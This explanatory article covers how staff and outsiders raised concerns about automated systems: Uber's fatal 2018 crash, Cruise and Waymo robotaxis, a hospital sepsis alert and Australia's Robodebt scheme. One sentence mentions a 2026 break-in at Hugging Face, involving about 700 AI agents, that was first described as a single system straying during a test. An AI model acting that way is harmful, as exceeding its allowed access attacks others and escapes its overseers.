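# High-stakes AI systems and the concerns raised by the people who run them

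## Who runs these systems, and how a concern travels

Organisations use artificial intelligence (AI) and other automated decision systems to drive cars, rank hospital patients, calculate welfare debts, brief military commanders and answer questions from millions of people. The employees who work with these systems every day are often the first to see one go wrong. When some of them speak up, some employers repair the fault, while others leave the warning unanswered until someone gets hurt. Most of what the public knows about these warnings comes from cases in which an inquiry, a lawsuit or a leak revealed internal messages.

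Adam Hart, a nurse at St. Rose Dominican Hospital in Henderson, Nevada, was helping in the emergency department a few years ago when the hospital's computer system flagged an elderly woman for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. According to Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room*, the charge nurse, who was directing the work, told him to follow protocol and start intravenous fluids. Hart had seen a dialysis catheter below the woman's collarbone. Her kidneys were not keeping up, and he warned that so much fluid could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead anyway because of the alert. He refused, and a physician who overheard the argument stepped in and changed the treatment.

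### Developers, deployers and operators

The developer is the organisation that builds an AI system or model. The deployer is the organisation that puts it to use, such as a hospital, an army or an insurer. An AI company that runs its own chatbot is both. An operator is a person who works with the system day to day, such as a test driver, nurse, caseworker, analyst, tester or reviewer of flagged conversations. Hart was an operator, and his hospital was the deployer.

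In the European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, "operator" has a different meaning from the one above. On the European Commission's *Article 3* page, it covers the organisations in the supply chain, from manufacturer to importer. *Subject Roles in the EU AI Act* (2025) identifies six primary categories of actor in that article, and the employee at the screen is not one of them. The Act's nearest term to "developer" is "provider", which also covers a body that has a system built for it and puts it into service under its own name. "Deployer" means much the same as above.

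Hart's refusal was an override, an operator's decision not to follow the system's output. Hospitals can make that power part of a job. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), which proposes a way of documenting human oversight, gives the clinician who reads head scans with an AI tool the authority to override, ignore or correct the tool's outputs and to start clinical escalation at once. These powers apply to one patient at a time, and the decision to stop using the tool across the hospital normally belongs to someone who doesn't see the scans.

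Other operators cannot override the system at all. For *From Tool to Agent*, Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026) interviewed 16 American workers in healthcare, finance and management about the systems they used. The clinicians kept the final say, but in banking, software approved or denied the loan and the banker explained the result to the customer. One loan officer described two friends in very similar situations, one approved and one denied, and said he could offer little beyond "I'm sorry". The researchers call this an accountability-authority asymmetry, meaning that workers answer for outcomes they did not decide and cannot change. The sample was small and recruited through mailing lists and workplace flyers, so the study can show how such an arrangement works but not how common it is.

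The split has causes besides neglect. Operators know things that never reach the database. Ziad Obermeyer, a health-policy professor at Berkeley, gave Scientific American the examples of how patients walk and answer questions. Managers see the rest of the operation, including how a halt would affect it. One interviewee, a supply-chain analyst, complained that colleagues ignored the scheduling system and that each departure from the schedule "breaks everything for everyone else". A deployer that let any employee switch off any system would ignore fewer warnings but have more needless stoppages.

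In *The Law of Stop* (2026), Oren Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University, asks four questions about any machine: what it is technically possible to stop, who may stop it, what evidence justifies stopping it, and whose knowledge counts. The answers are easy for an escalator, since anyone who sees a fall may press the red button. Even this arrangement can fail. In February 2026, riders at a station in Somerville, Massachusetts, passed a man caught in the steps for more than twenty minutes before a transit employee stopped the escalator, and he died ten days later. Most AI systems have no such button for the person who notices a problem.

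Perez also tried to count how often anyone stops a harmful system, using the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of reported AI harms and near harms. He kept 1,213 incidents in which the AI was central to the harm. In 972 of them, about 80 per cent, nothing stopped the system. Companies, agencies, courts and infrastructure providers stopped it in 209 of the other 241, and technical cut-offs inside the system did so in 32. Among the 972, Perez classes 340 as cases where someone had the means to stop the system and did not use them. In another 506, the technical means existed but nobody had the legal or institutional authority to use them.

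The 80 per cent figure is more reliable than the breakdown beneath it. Two language models did the first coding. Before Perez settled their disagreements, the models agreed on what stopped the system in about 80 per cent of incidents, but on whether a stop had been feasible in only about 60 per cent. The catalogue also includes only incidents that became public. A fault that a test driver reports and engineers promptly repair will probably never appear in it, so the figures cannot show how often employers ignore their staff.

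*Who Can Say No?* (2026) asks AI companies and their customers who inside the organisation can stop a system, as opposed to recommending a stop or asking for a delay. Its model is the rocket launch, where controllers poll every station in turn and a single "no-go" holds the countdown. Liu, Schwarzenbach and Shi (2025), in *Human Resilience in the AI Era*, consider monitoring of limited value when nobody has the authority to pause the system or redirect a case. Few operators can stop a system themselves, but they can tell someone who might be able to.

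### The path of a concern

A concern is a statement, made inside an organisation, that a system is or may be unsafe, unreliable or unlawful. Escalation means passing that concern to someone with more authority to act on it. There are five steps between a fault and any remedy, and a concern can fail at each one. Someone notices the fault, puts the concern into words and chooses whom to tell, then the recipient judges it and the organisation acts or does not.

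People often first notice a problem through a near miss, an event that could have caused serious harm but did not. If Hart was right about the fluids, his patient's case was one. Near misses are hard to use as evidence because the harm that would prove the concern never happens. The AI Incident Database lists Hart's case as *Incident 1374*, with "purportedly" and "reportedly" in the title. Near misses also fit poorly into the law. The EU Act defines a "serious incident" as one that leads, directly or indirectly, to a listed harm such as death, serious damage to health or a breach of fundamental rights. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) notes that the Commission's guidance reads "incident" broadly enough to include deviations with only potential consequences, but a serious incident still requires actual harm.

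A concern can be hard to put into words. Hart could point to a catheter, but the loan officer's system returned "no" or "refer with caution" and gave him nothing he could dispute. Workplace habit can also discourage objections. A recruiting director told Lee and colleagues that once the software has made a recommendation, "choosing something else feels like the decision that needs defending". Some employees say nothing at this point, for reasons that researchers have studied at length. Spoken objections leave little trace, but there is still a record of the 890-word email that Robbie Miller, a manager in Uber's self-driving test operation, sent to executives and lawyers days before one of the company's cars killed a pedestrian in 2018.

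Operators can most easily take a concern to their own manager, who usually has little power over the system itself. A safety or compliance team can investigate. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) describes this process at an AI lab. Staff report odd model behaviour through an internal chat platform, and other staff decide how intensively to investigate, with an executive-level safety officer and board-level oversight above them. A separate anonymous channel handles breaches of policy. If the deployer bought the system, someone can also complain to the supplier, who may be the only party able to change the software. Concerns can also go outside these organisations, to the regulator or the press. Which of these routes the law protects varies from place to place.

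People tend to raise a concern first with those closest to them in the organisation. Colleen Taylor was a compliance officer on Robodebt, an Australian scheme that raised debts against welfare recipients by averaging their income. She wrote to her supervisor and a help desk in 2016, then to the head of her department in February 2017, according to The Mandarin's *Frank and fearless advice in the robodebt royal commission final report*. *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office from 30 Case Studies* (2026) found a similar pattern in a sample from several industries, with whistleblowers turning to more independent, external recipients over time. Over 90 per cent of them were insiders, and only 13 per cent reported anonymously. The sample came from public lists of notable cases, so it leaves out people whose first report resolved the problem.

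Some writers want to decide in advance who should hear a concern, and in what order. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) suggests that outside evaluators working inside AI companies take a serious finding first to a designated senior safety employee, then to an independent oversight body, and in exceptional cases to government. It acknowledges that the external stages may be hard to establish while such assessments remain voluntary.

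The recipient then has to judge whether the concern is true, how bad the fault is and whose job it is to deal with it. They may mistake a sound objection for a bad attitude. Melissa Beebe, a nurse and union representative at UC Davis Health in California, felt that her hospital saw nurses who questioned a new wearable monitor, the BioButton, as resistant to technology. Operators can also be wrong. They see a small part of the system's work, and a manager who turns a concern down may have test results that the operator has never seen. A fair assessment of the decision considers what the recipient knew at the time.

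Last comes the organisation's answer, which may be:

- to fix the fault;
- to limit the system's use, for instance by sending some tasks to a weaker but more trusted model or back to people;
- to pause it, as Uber paused its road tests after the 2018 death;
- to withdraw it, as Microsoft did with its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of the first racist posts;
- to decline, as the charge nurse did;
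- to give no reply at all.

Uber and Microsoft both stopped their systems after public harm or embarrassment. Miller's email may have gone unanswered. The Week's *Uber was warned of driverless car dangers before fatal crash*, repeating the Daily Mail, reported that none of the executives replied.

UC Davis Health stopped using the BioButton after a pilot of about a year. Beebe says this was because nurses were catching the sickest patients' problems much faster than the device. The hospital says the alerts offered no clear advantage over the monitors it already had. The two accounts are compatible, but neither establishes that the nurses' questions caused the decision. Showing that would take the minutes of the meeting or a similar record.

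### What the evidence can establish

The record of such cases comes from official inquiries, court filings, journalism and organisations' own accounts, and they differ a good deal in strength.

Official inquiries have the widest access to evidence. An Australian royal commission can compel people to testify and hand over documents, so the Robodebt Royal Commission's *Report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme* (2023) could set out who received which warning and when. Inquiries still have to infer some of what happened. Where the Robodebt Royal Commission lacked direct evidence, it based its conclusions on emails, briefs and other documents. It also issued a corrected edition of its report four days after the first. An inquiry answers only the question in its terms of reference. Australia's anti-corruption commission, the NACC (2026), later examined six people whom the Royal Commission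 had referred to it, and asked whether their actions met the legal definition of corrupt conduct, which even badly mishandling a warning does not necessarily meet.

Court filings need more caution, since a complaint sets out only what one side alleges. In the United States, a judge deciding early on whether a suit may proceed generally assumes that the alleged facts are true, so a ruling that lets the case continue doesn't confirm them. Internal documents that the parties had to disclose and testimony under oath are stronger evidence, though many suits settle before a court weighs either. A final judgment or order is firmer, but only on the questions the court decided. When an Australian court set aside a Robodebt debt in 2019, it settled the debt's legal standing but not who in the department had known what.

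Journalism can rely on documents or on people. The Information, a technology news site, published Miller's email and checked its claims with current and former Uber employees; Fortune (2018) then relayed the story via TechCrunch. A leaked email is good evidence that somebody warned certain people on a certain date, but not that the warning was correct. Accounts from unnamed staff are weaker evidence because readers cannot judge their position or motives, though fear for one's job is an ordinary reason to ask for anonymity. Accounts based on named witnesses can also conflict. In Scientific American's version of the Hart episode, the physician ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid; in Euronews' *As AI reshapes patient care, human nurses are pushing back* (2025), which carries the Associated Press account, the patient received a slow infusion of fluids. The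 two versions agree on the alert, the objection, the order to proceed and the physician's intervention. Both seem to depend mainly on Hart, and the hospital would not discuss the case.

Organisations' accounts of themselves establish what they have promised or conceded. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) examined one developer's safety framework, which lets any employee raise concerns about breaches through a company policy. The evaluators gave the framework 25 per cent for "speak-up culture" because it guaranteed neither anonymity nor protection from retaliation. A written policy is also no evidence that anyone has used it. First statements after an accident deserve particular suspicion, even when nobody intends to mislead. In July 2026 OpenAI described a break-in at the AI company Hugging Face as the work of a single system straying during a test. Perez notes that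 reports published in August superseded that account and put the number of agents in the attack at about 700. Admissions are more credible when they damage the organisation making them.

### Cases with fixed rules

Robodebt used no machine learning. IDM's *Robodebt report highlights automation risk* quotes the lawyer Raymond Sun, who called it "not technically an AI system". The EU Act probably wouldn't cover Robodebt either, because the Act applies to systems that infer how to produce their outputs, and people had written Robodebt's formula in advance. Other sources have a broader scope. Lee and colleagues count rule-based software as decision-support AI, the AI Incident Database lists Robodebt among its incidents, and Parliament of Australia's *Automated decision-making* treats the automation of official decisions as a practice that predates AI and includes simple payment formulas.

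Robodebt is worth studying alongside chatbots and self-driving cars because it is well documented. Few AI companies have had to open their internal email to a public inquiry, but in Robodebt's case readers can follow a caseworker's warning upwards almost message by message. Like the loan officer, Taylor worked with results she had no power to change. However, a caseworker with payslips and a calculator can show exactly where an averaging rule goes wrong, while a nurse cannot rework a learned risk score by hand. Rule-based cases therefore probably make the first two steps, noticing a fault and putting it into words, look easier than they are with machine learning. The kind of software matters less after the email is sent, when the outcome depends on rank, habit and incentive.

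## Self-driving cars: Uber's test programme in 2018 and complaints about robotaxis since

Robbie Miller emailed Uber's executives on Tuesday, 13 March 2018. At 9:58 p.m. on Sunday, 18 March, one of the company's test cars struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber both developed the driving software and operated the fleet. Rafaela Vasquez, who was in the driver's seat, was one of 254 operators at its Tempe centre.

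The fullest account of the crash is the National Transportation Safety Board's report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019). The NTSB is an independent federal agency that investigates transport accidents to find their causes and make recommendations. It does not assign blame, and federal law bars the use of its reports in lawsuits for damages over the same accident.

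### The last six seconds

The car was a Volvo XC90 that Uber had fitted with radar, cameras and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. It was travelling at about 44 mph on a lit road with a 45 mph limit. Herzberg was crossing from the central median at a point with no crosswalk.

| Seconds before impact | How the software classed Herzberg | What the car did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle, not in the car's path | Held its course |
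| 5.2 | "Other" (unknown object), standing still | Held its course |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Switched between vehicle and "other", either standing still or driving along the next lane | Held its course |
| 2.6 to 2.5 | Bicycle, at first standing still, then riding along the next lane | Held its course |
| 1.5 | "Other", partly in the car's lane | Planned to steer round her |
| 1.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Registered an emergency and held back braking for one second |
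| 0.2 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Sounded an alert and began a gentle slowdown |
| 0.02 | Bicycle, fully in the car's path | Vasquez turned the wheel at 39 mph |

The NTSB found no sensor fault on the trip, and the radar detected Herzberg from about 350 feet away. The weakness was in how the software predicted movement. It assigned each object a likely goal based on its class, predicting for example that a vehicle in a traffic lane would continue along the lane, and refined the prediction using the object's earlier positions. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded those positions. Herzberg was walking across the road the whole time, but each time the software reclassified her, it treated her as a new object with no history, and usually as a stationary one.

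The software also made no allowance for pedestrians who cross outside a crosswalk. Uber's operators told the NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers, and their training included a closed course with motorised pedestrian dummies. Uber's test cars had covered the Tempe route about 50,000 times.

Uber's engineers deliberately added the one-second delay because they worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. When avoiding a collision would take braking harder than a set limit (about 0.71 g), the software did not brake for a second while it checked the hazard and left the operator time to take over. It did not alert the operator when this second began. If braking within the limit could still prevent the crash afterwards, the car would brake up to the limit. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow gently, because Uber had not designed it to brake hard just to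 reduce the force of an impact. Vasquez's alert came a fifth of a second before the car hit Herzberg, too late for anyone to react.

The Volvo had left the factory with its own system for warning of collisions and braking for pedestrians and cyclists, but that system switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Uber and Volvo said this was because both sets of radar used the same frequencies and the brakes had no way to rank competing commands. Volvo later simulated the crash with its system on, assuming ideal sensors, in 20 versions of Herzberg's walk. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. Thatcham Research, a British testing centre, restaged the crash with a real XC90 and a dummy, and the car either avoided the dummy or slowed sharply before hitting it. Uber later removed both obstacles to running the two systems together by changing its radar frequency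 and agreeing a priority rule with Volvo.

That left Vasquez as the only safeguard. Video from inside the car shows her looking down towards the bottom of the centre console for 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads, and her phone was streaming a television show throughout. She told investigators she had been using the tablet on which operators logged events, but it recorded no input from her just before the crash. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to react and prevent the crash.

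### The second operator and Miller's email

Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each test car. One sat behind the wheel, and the other sat in the passenger seat with a laptop, following the car's path and noting anything odd. In September and October, Uber cut the crew to one person. The company told the NTSB that a new tablet had made the note-taking simpler and that the change let it run more cars. Fortune (2019) reported that other developers, including the General Motors company Cruise, kept two people on board.

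After the crash, The New York Times reported that employees had raised safety concerns with managers when Uber moved to a single operator in each car. It relied on unnamed people familiar with the programme. Mother Jones' *Uber Really Shouldn't Be In the Driverless Car Business* (2018) quotes the same report on Uber's internal documents. The report said that in March 2018 the company was struggling to reach its target of 13 miles per human intervention in Arizona, and that managers there were preparing a glitch-free ride for the chief executive, Dara Khosrowshahi, under the heading "Milestone 1: Confidence". No published record shows what managers told the staff who objected. The NTSB later agreed with those staff, finding that the change gave the remaining operator more to do and removed a person who might have spotted a hazard or reminded the driver to watch the road.

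Miller, whom Fortune (2018) describes as head of Uber's self-driving truck operation, could see more of the programme than one operator could. According to The Information, the seven people he wrote to included Eric Meyhofer, who ran the self-driving unit, and Jon Thomason, its vice-president of software.

He wrote that the cars were "routinely in accidents resulting in damage" and blamed both the technology and the people supervising it. A car was damaged nearly every other day in February, and he thought Uber shouldn't be hitting things every 15,000 miles. According to Smart Cities Dive, he also wrote that operators had to take control every one to three miles, far worse than the 13-mile target, though the two measures may not count the same events. Gizmodo quotes him as writing that repeated infractions for poor driving "rarely results in termination", and reports that several operators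 did not seem to him properly vetted or trained.

Miller also complained about how Uber handled incident reports. After an Uber car nearly caused a crash in November 2017, he reported it and urged colleagues to investigate. According to Packt's *Uber manager warned the leadership team of the inadequacy of safety procedures*, he says he was told that "incidents like that happen all of the time." He listed other events that nobody had promptly investigated, including a collision and a car that mounted the sidewalk. Leftlane News' *Uber manager warned top brass of safety problems days before fatal accident* (2018) reports that he proposed, among other things, putting a second person back in each car.

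Nobody has produced evidence that Uber acted on the email before the crash. The Week, again relying on the Daily Mail, reports that Miller left three days after he sent it, and SiliconANGLE's *Email reveals Uber execs were aware of safety issues before fatal crash* (2018) also reports that he left that month. The recipients had only three full working days before the crash, which was too little time to retrain a workforce but enough to take the cars off the road, as Uber did the day after Herzberg died. The report on the near miss is more damaging, because managers had four months to act on it. When the email became public in December 2018, Uber said it was focused on returning to the road safely, but it did not address Miller's specific claims.

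The NTSB's evidence allows a partial check on those claims. Uber's records listed 37 crashes and incidents involving cars in autonomous mode between September 2016 and March 2018, not counting Tempe. Another vehicle hit the test car in 33 of them, and the test car hit something in only two. That is about two events a month, far below the rate of damage Miller described for February. The published evidence doesn't explain the difference. Miller may have been including damage that happened while a person was driving, or scrapes too small for the company's list, or the list may have been incomplete.

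His point about dismissals is only partly right. Between April 2017 and February 2018, Uber identified 18 operators who had broken its phone rule, dismissed nine and retrained the rest. But managers seldom watched video from the driver-facing cameras, and usually only after someone had reported a possible infraction. Investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's video before the crash. She had completed at least three weeks of training, driven the route 73 times in autonomous mode, and received a performance award for the last quarter of 2017. Better training might not have changed much that night, but someone checking the cameras could have seen where she was looking.

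### What the NTSB found, and whom prosecutors charged

The NTSB gave the probable cause as Vasquez's failure to monitor the road and the car because she was distracted by her phone. It found that Uber had contributed by assessing risk inadequately, overseeing its operators ineffectively, and doing too little about automation complacency, the well-documented tendency of people to stop watching a machine that rarely fails. It traced all three failures to an inadequate safety culture. It also cited Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice-chairman, called the crash "predictable and avoidable" in an added statement.

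Uber's self-driving unit employed more than 1,000 people but had no safety division, no formal safety plan and no dedicated safety manager. The head of operations, who had no experience in safety management, also managed safety. With no independent safety office to write to, Miller had to raise his concern with executives responsible for the programme he was criticising, and with their lawyers.

Uber went back to public roads in December 2018, on a one-mile loop in Pittsburgh at no more than 25 mph. Each car again carried two people, and a new camera sounded a chime when the driver looked away for several seconds. The company had set up a separate safety department and introduced what it called concern reporting, which let any employee raise an issue and ask for testing to stop. When Uber simulated the crash with newer software, the car braked more than four seconds before the original moment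 of impact, though nobody outside the company appears to have repeated the simulation.

Only Vasquez faced criminal charges. In March 2019 the Yavapai County Attorney, who had taken over the case from the county where the crash happened, announced that she saw no basis for holding Uber criminally liable. A grand jury indicted Vasquez for negligent homicide in 2020. She pleaded guilty in 2023 to the lesser offence of endangerment, and a judge gave her three years' supervised probation. The decision not to charge Uber came eight months before the NTSB published its findings on the company. It covered only criminal liability, and poor safety management is not in itself a crime.

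### San Francisco's firefighters and Cruise

When a car has no driver, the people best placed to notice a fault may be others on the road. In San Francisco, many of them were firefighters. Cruise and Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, were both running driverless cars there by 2022, and fire crews began filing incident reports about them. Because the firefighters didn't work for either company, they had no manager there to complain to, and they took their complaints to city officials and the state.

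The reports described cars that blocked fire engines, entered emergency scenes or drove towards hoses. In January 2023 firefighters smashed the front window of a Cruise car to stop it running over their hoses at a fire. By August the department had counted 55 incidents that year. The fire chief, Jeanine Nicholson, told state regulators that her crews could not look after driverless cars while they were fighting fires. On 10 August the California Public Utilities Commission voted three to one to let both companies charge for driverless rides across the city at any hour.

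The most serious dispute concerned an incident on 14 August. The fire department reported that two stationary Cruise cars had delayed an ambulance carrying an injured pedestrian, who later died. Cruise denied this, saying that one car had left promptly, that traffic could still pass the other, and that the ambulance had set off as soon as its crew had loaded the patient. On 17 August a Cruise car collided with a fire engine, and the next day the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) asked Cruise to halve its fleet while the department investigated.

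On 2 October 2023 a car with a human driver hit a woman in the city centre and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which struck her and stopped. The Cruise car then tried to pull over with her underneath and dragged her about 20 feet. On 24 October the DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits, mainly because it considered the cars unsafe for the public and said Cruise had misrepresented their safety. Officials said the company had not shown them the part of the video that showed the dragging. Cruise said it had played them the whole recording. A law firm hired by Cruise reported in January 2024 that staff had tried to play the full video over a poor connection and had never mentioned the dragging aloud. The firm blamed bad leadership and an adversarial attitude to regulators, and did not find that executives had set out to deceive.

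Cruise halted its driverless cars nationwide two days after the suspension. Its chief executive resigned in November. In 2024 the company admitted to federal prosecutors that it had filed a false report about the crash, and General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis that December.

The firefighters had complained mainly about cars that stopped in the way, whereas the car in the October crash did its worst harm by moving when it should have stayed put, so the crash does not prove that they had been right. Both problems involved a vehicle that handled an unusual scene badly with nobody on board to correct it. The state had the fire department's reports when it expanded the service in August. It withdrew permission only after a serious injury and a dispute over whether the company had been candid.

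### Austin's school buses and Waymo

Austin's school district had video to support its complaint, because its buses carry cameras that record drivers who pass illegally while a bus is stopped with its red lights flashing and its stop arm out. In September 2025 an Atlanta television station showed a Waymo car driving round a stopped school bus. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety, opened an investigation the next month (Michigan Public, 2025). According to FOX 7 Austin's *Waymo to file voluntary software recall*, the Atlanta case prompted the Austin district to review its own footage, which showed Waymo cars driving round stopped buses from the first week of the school year.

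The district's transport director, Kris Hafezizadeh, told School Transportation News that the cars treated a school bus like a stop sign, and that some did not stop at all (*Waymo driverless vehicles continue to illegally pass school buses*). Waymo told the district on 5 November that it had updated the software to fix the problem. The district then recorded five more violations in about two weeks.

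On 20 November the Austin school district's lawyer asked Waymo in a letter to stop driving from 5:20 to 9:30 a.m. and from 3 to 7 p.m. Community Impact's *Waymo recalls software after self-driving cars pass Austin ISD school buses* (2025) reported that the district had by then recorded 19 illegal passes of its school buses, about 1.5 a week. The district could not order Waymo to stop, because a 2017 Texas law bars local authorities from regulating automated vehicles. According to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*, NHTSA stepped up its inquiry after receiving the letter and gave Waymo until 20 January to answer questions about its fixes and its driving near schools.

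Waymo refused to suspend service. Wayne Sneed, the district's police chief, told WSMV's *Self-driving Waymo vehicles repeatedly passed stopped school buses, officials say* (2025) that the company "did not agree with our risk assessment and respectfully declined to stop operating". Waymo did accept that its software was partly at fault, because a car might slow or stop for a school bus and then carry on. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reported in early December that the company would file a voluntary recall, the formal procedure for correcting a safety defect. The remedy was a software update that Waymo had already installed on 17 November. Waymo believed that the update made its cars better than human drivers around school buses, and it pointed out that nobody had reported an injury.

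The district's counts suggest that the November update helped but did not fix the problem. The total number of illegal passes by Waymo cars rose from 19 on 20 November to 23 by late January, a period of nine weeks that included school holidays. Comparing Waymo with human drivers is harder. Austin's cameras catch a little over 7,000 illegal passes a year, nearly all by ordinary motorists, but ordinary motorists also far outnumber Waymo cars. A fair test would compare how often each kind of driver passes a stopped bus out of all the times it meets one, and the district's totals are not enough to calculate that.

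On 12 January 2026, a Waymo car in Austin sent a question to a remote worker in Novi, Michigan. According to the NTSB, which opened its own investigation on 23 January, the worker replied "No". The car then drove past a school bus while its stop arms were still out, and a car following it did the same. Six vehicles passed the bus, and no crash followed. Having a person available to check the software's judgement did not prevent the illegal pass. Two days later, another Waymo car was the subject of a report involving a bus on a route for pupils with special needs.

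The district repeated its request that month, and Education Week (2026) reported that Atlanta's schools had made a similar one. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, an inquiry into whether a recall has fixed the defect. Chen (2026), in *NHTSA investigates if Waymo robotaxis are still running school bus stop signs*, reported that the agency was questioning how well the 2025 software recall had worked. That recall covered 3,067 vehicles, according to Wilson (2026), in *Waymo under NHTSA recall query for school bus*, while Dobler (2026), in *US-Verkehrsaufsicht untersucht Waymo-Robotaxis wegen Schulbussen*, reported that 2,895 are now under examination. Opening a query does not mean that the agency has found the remedy inadequate.

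Texas Public Radio's *Waymo and Tesla brought driverless cars to San Antonio in 2026* (2026) reported on 1 December that Waymo had added 771 vehicles to its Texas fleet in six months. New state rules require companies running driverless cars to register with Texas, draw up emergency plans with local police and take part in a public portal.

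## Robodebt: Australian welfare staff and an unlawful debt calculation

Most of the people who warned about Robodebt worked for the government that ran it, and several were lawyers or senior officials. The Department of Human Services, which paid welfare benefits through its Centrelink offices, designed and ran the scheme. The Department of Social Services was responsible for the underlying law, and its minister took the plan to Cabinet. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) condenses the Royal Commission's findings chapter by chapter.

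### The averaging rule

Australian law assessed a welfare recipient's wages fortnight by fortnight. Someone who earned nothing in one fortnight could receive the full benefit for it, no matter how much they earned later in the year. But the tax office's data showed only what each employer had paid over the whole year.

According to the National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026), the software followed a fixed rule that divided the annual income figure by 26 and compared the result with the earnings the person had reported for each fortnight on benefit. If the average was higher, the department invited the person to prove that they had not under-reported. If they could not, the department demanded the money back. Reviews went back to the 2010–11 financial year, so some people needed payslips from jobs they had left years earlier.

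An example with invented figures shows how the rule went wrong. Suppose someone earns A$2,000 in each of 13 fortnights and nothing in the other 13. In the fortnights without earnings, they receive a benefit of A$500, which would fall by 50 cents for every dollar earned above A$100. The software treats their annual income of A$26,000 as A$1,000 every fortnight. That is A$900 above the threshold, so by this calculation the benefit should have been A$450 lower in each fortnight they received it.

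| In the 13 fortnights on benefit | Actual earnings | Averaged earnings |
|---|---|---|
| Earnings per fortnight | A$0 | A$1,000 |
| Benefit due per fortnight | A$500 | A$50 |
| Benefit due in total | A$6,500 | A$650 |
| Apparent debt | A$0 | A$5,850 |

This person reported their earnings correctly but appears to owe nine-tenths of what they received. Someone who had secretly earned A$1,000 every fortnight would have the same annual total, so the two cases would look identical in the tax data.

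Before Robodebt, officials seldom used averaging. When they did, the recipient had usually agreed to it and there was other evidence that their pay was regular. In 2014 Human Services compared averaged debts with debts its staff had worked out by hand, and just over 95 per cent of them differed. The department therefore had evidence before the scheme began that the method rarely gave the right answer, although the percentage does not measure how large the errors were.

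### The legal objections of 2014 and 2015

The idea came from Human Services' compliance branch, which was under pressure to review more cases. In a June 2014 paper, the branch claimed that the law was no obstacle, but the provision it cited allowed averaging only in particular circumstances. Tenille Collins, an assistant director in the branch, was uneasy that nobody had tested the proposal with policy staff, lawyers or outsiders. The Mandarin reports that Jason Ryman, a director who worked on it, shared her reservations but felt he had no time to act on them.

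Social Services officials heard about the plan in October 2014, at informal meetings where nobody took minutes. In November David Mason, an acting director at the department, wrote that it would not support the plan because the law required a fortnightly assessment. The department's lawyers then advised that a debt calculated from a yearly average "may not be derived consistently with the legislative framework", in internal advice dated 18 December in the exhibit list of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme. According to the legal magazine LSJ, the Royal Commission found no evidence that Social Services told Human Services about its objection at the time.

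It did so in January 2015. Andrew Whitecross, an acting group manager, strongly advised his deputy secretary, Serena Wilson, against the proposal. Wilson replied that she would raise it with her counterpart at Human Services, and her department sent Human Services a list of its objections. Mark Withnell, the general manager responsible for the plan, forwarded the list to his staff with the instruction "DO NOT FORWARD". Withnell, Ryman and a colleague later accepted that the response Ryman drafted did not sensibly address the legal advice. Withnell does not appear to have sent the response.

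Instead, Social Services received a new draft of the briefing for its minister, Scott Morrison, from which Withnell had removed every reference to averaging and to the need for new legislation. After Social Services intervened again, the version Morrison signed on 20 February stated that the plan needed a change in the law, but did not make clear that averaging was the reason. The proposal that reached Cabinet's Expenditure Review Committee on 25 March left averaging out again. It stated that there would be "no change to how income is assessed or overpayments calculated", and the committee approved it.

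Wilson said she had not known that Human Services would go on using averaging. The Royal Commission accepted this but concluded that she had avoided asking too closely, because Human Services resisted the advice and the minister wanted the scheme. Her department, Social Services, had objected in writing to the people who could change the plan. They changed how the plan was described but kept averaging, and nobody at Social Services checked whether they had dropped it.

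### Colleen Taylor, her colleagues and the union

Human Services tested the process on 2,600 recipients in mid-2015. About 60 per cent did not respond, far above the share assumed in the budget, and the scheme's rules allowed the department to use the average for them. Staff drafted a briefing on the pilot for the department's secretary, Kathryn Campbell, but according to an email that November, Withnell had decided not to send it to her. By then a manual version of the scheme had been running since 1 July.

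Colleen Taylor, the compliance officer, had seen that the process did not gather the information she needed to establish whether a debt existed. In her first emails, in early 2016, she objected that the department was asking staff to "ignore evidence that no debt exists", which she regarded as fraud. She raised the matter with her supervisor and the help desk, then with her assistant director and director. The department kept the calculation and launched the online version on 11 July.

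On 25 January 2017, while the scheme was being widely criticised in the news, Campbell emailed her staff that nothing had changed in how the department assessed income or calculated debts. The Royal Commission found that this was false. Taylor replied that Campbell had been "misled", according to The Canberra Times, and described how much had changed in the previous 18 months. The Attorney-General's Department dates Taylor's reply to the same day, while The Mandarin puts it in February.

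Taylor also told the department that "we should not be the ones stealing from our customers". Bill Shorten, by then the minister in charge, praised this line in the Department of Social Services' *Robodebt saga shows need for frank and fearless public service*. Taylor had assumed that her secretary, Campbell, did not know the facts, but the Royal Commission concluded that Campbell had known since 2015 that the Cabinet proposal was misleading, and that in 2017 she failed to engage with concerns raised by Taylor and another whistleblower.

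Other frontline staff described similar frustration. Some feared they were giving clients wrong advice, and one had listened to suicide attempts over the phone. Anonymous public servants said they had felt silenced when they objected, and some left. The Royal Commission warned against treating this evidence as typical of all staff, since it came from those who chose to give it. But it found that Human Services had not consulted frontline employees before the launch, and that managers' focus on savings and numbers meant stopping the scheme was never an option. That pressure was less direct than at the American insurer UnitedHealth, which reportedly measured case managers against a software prediction.

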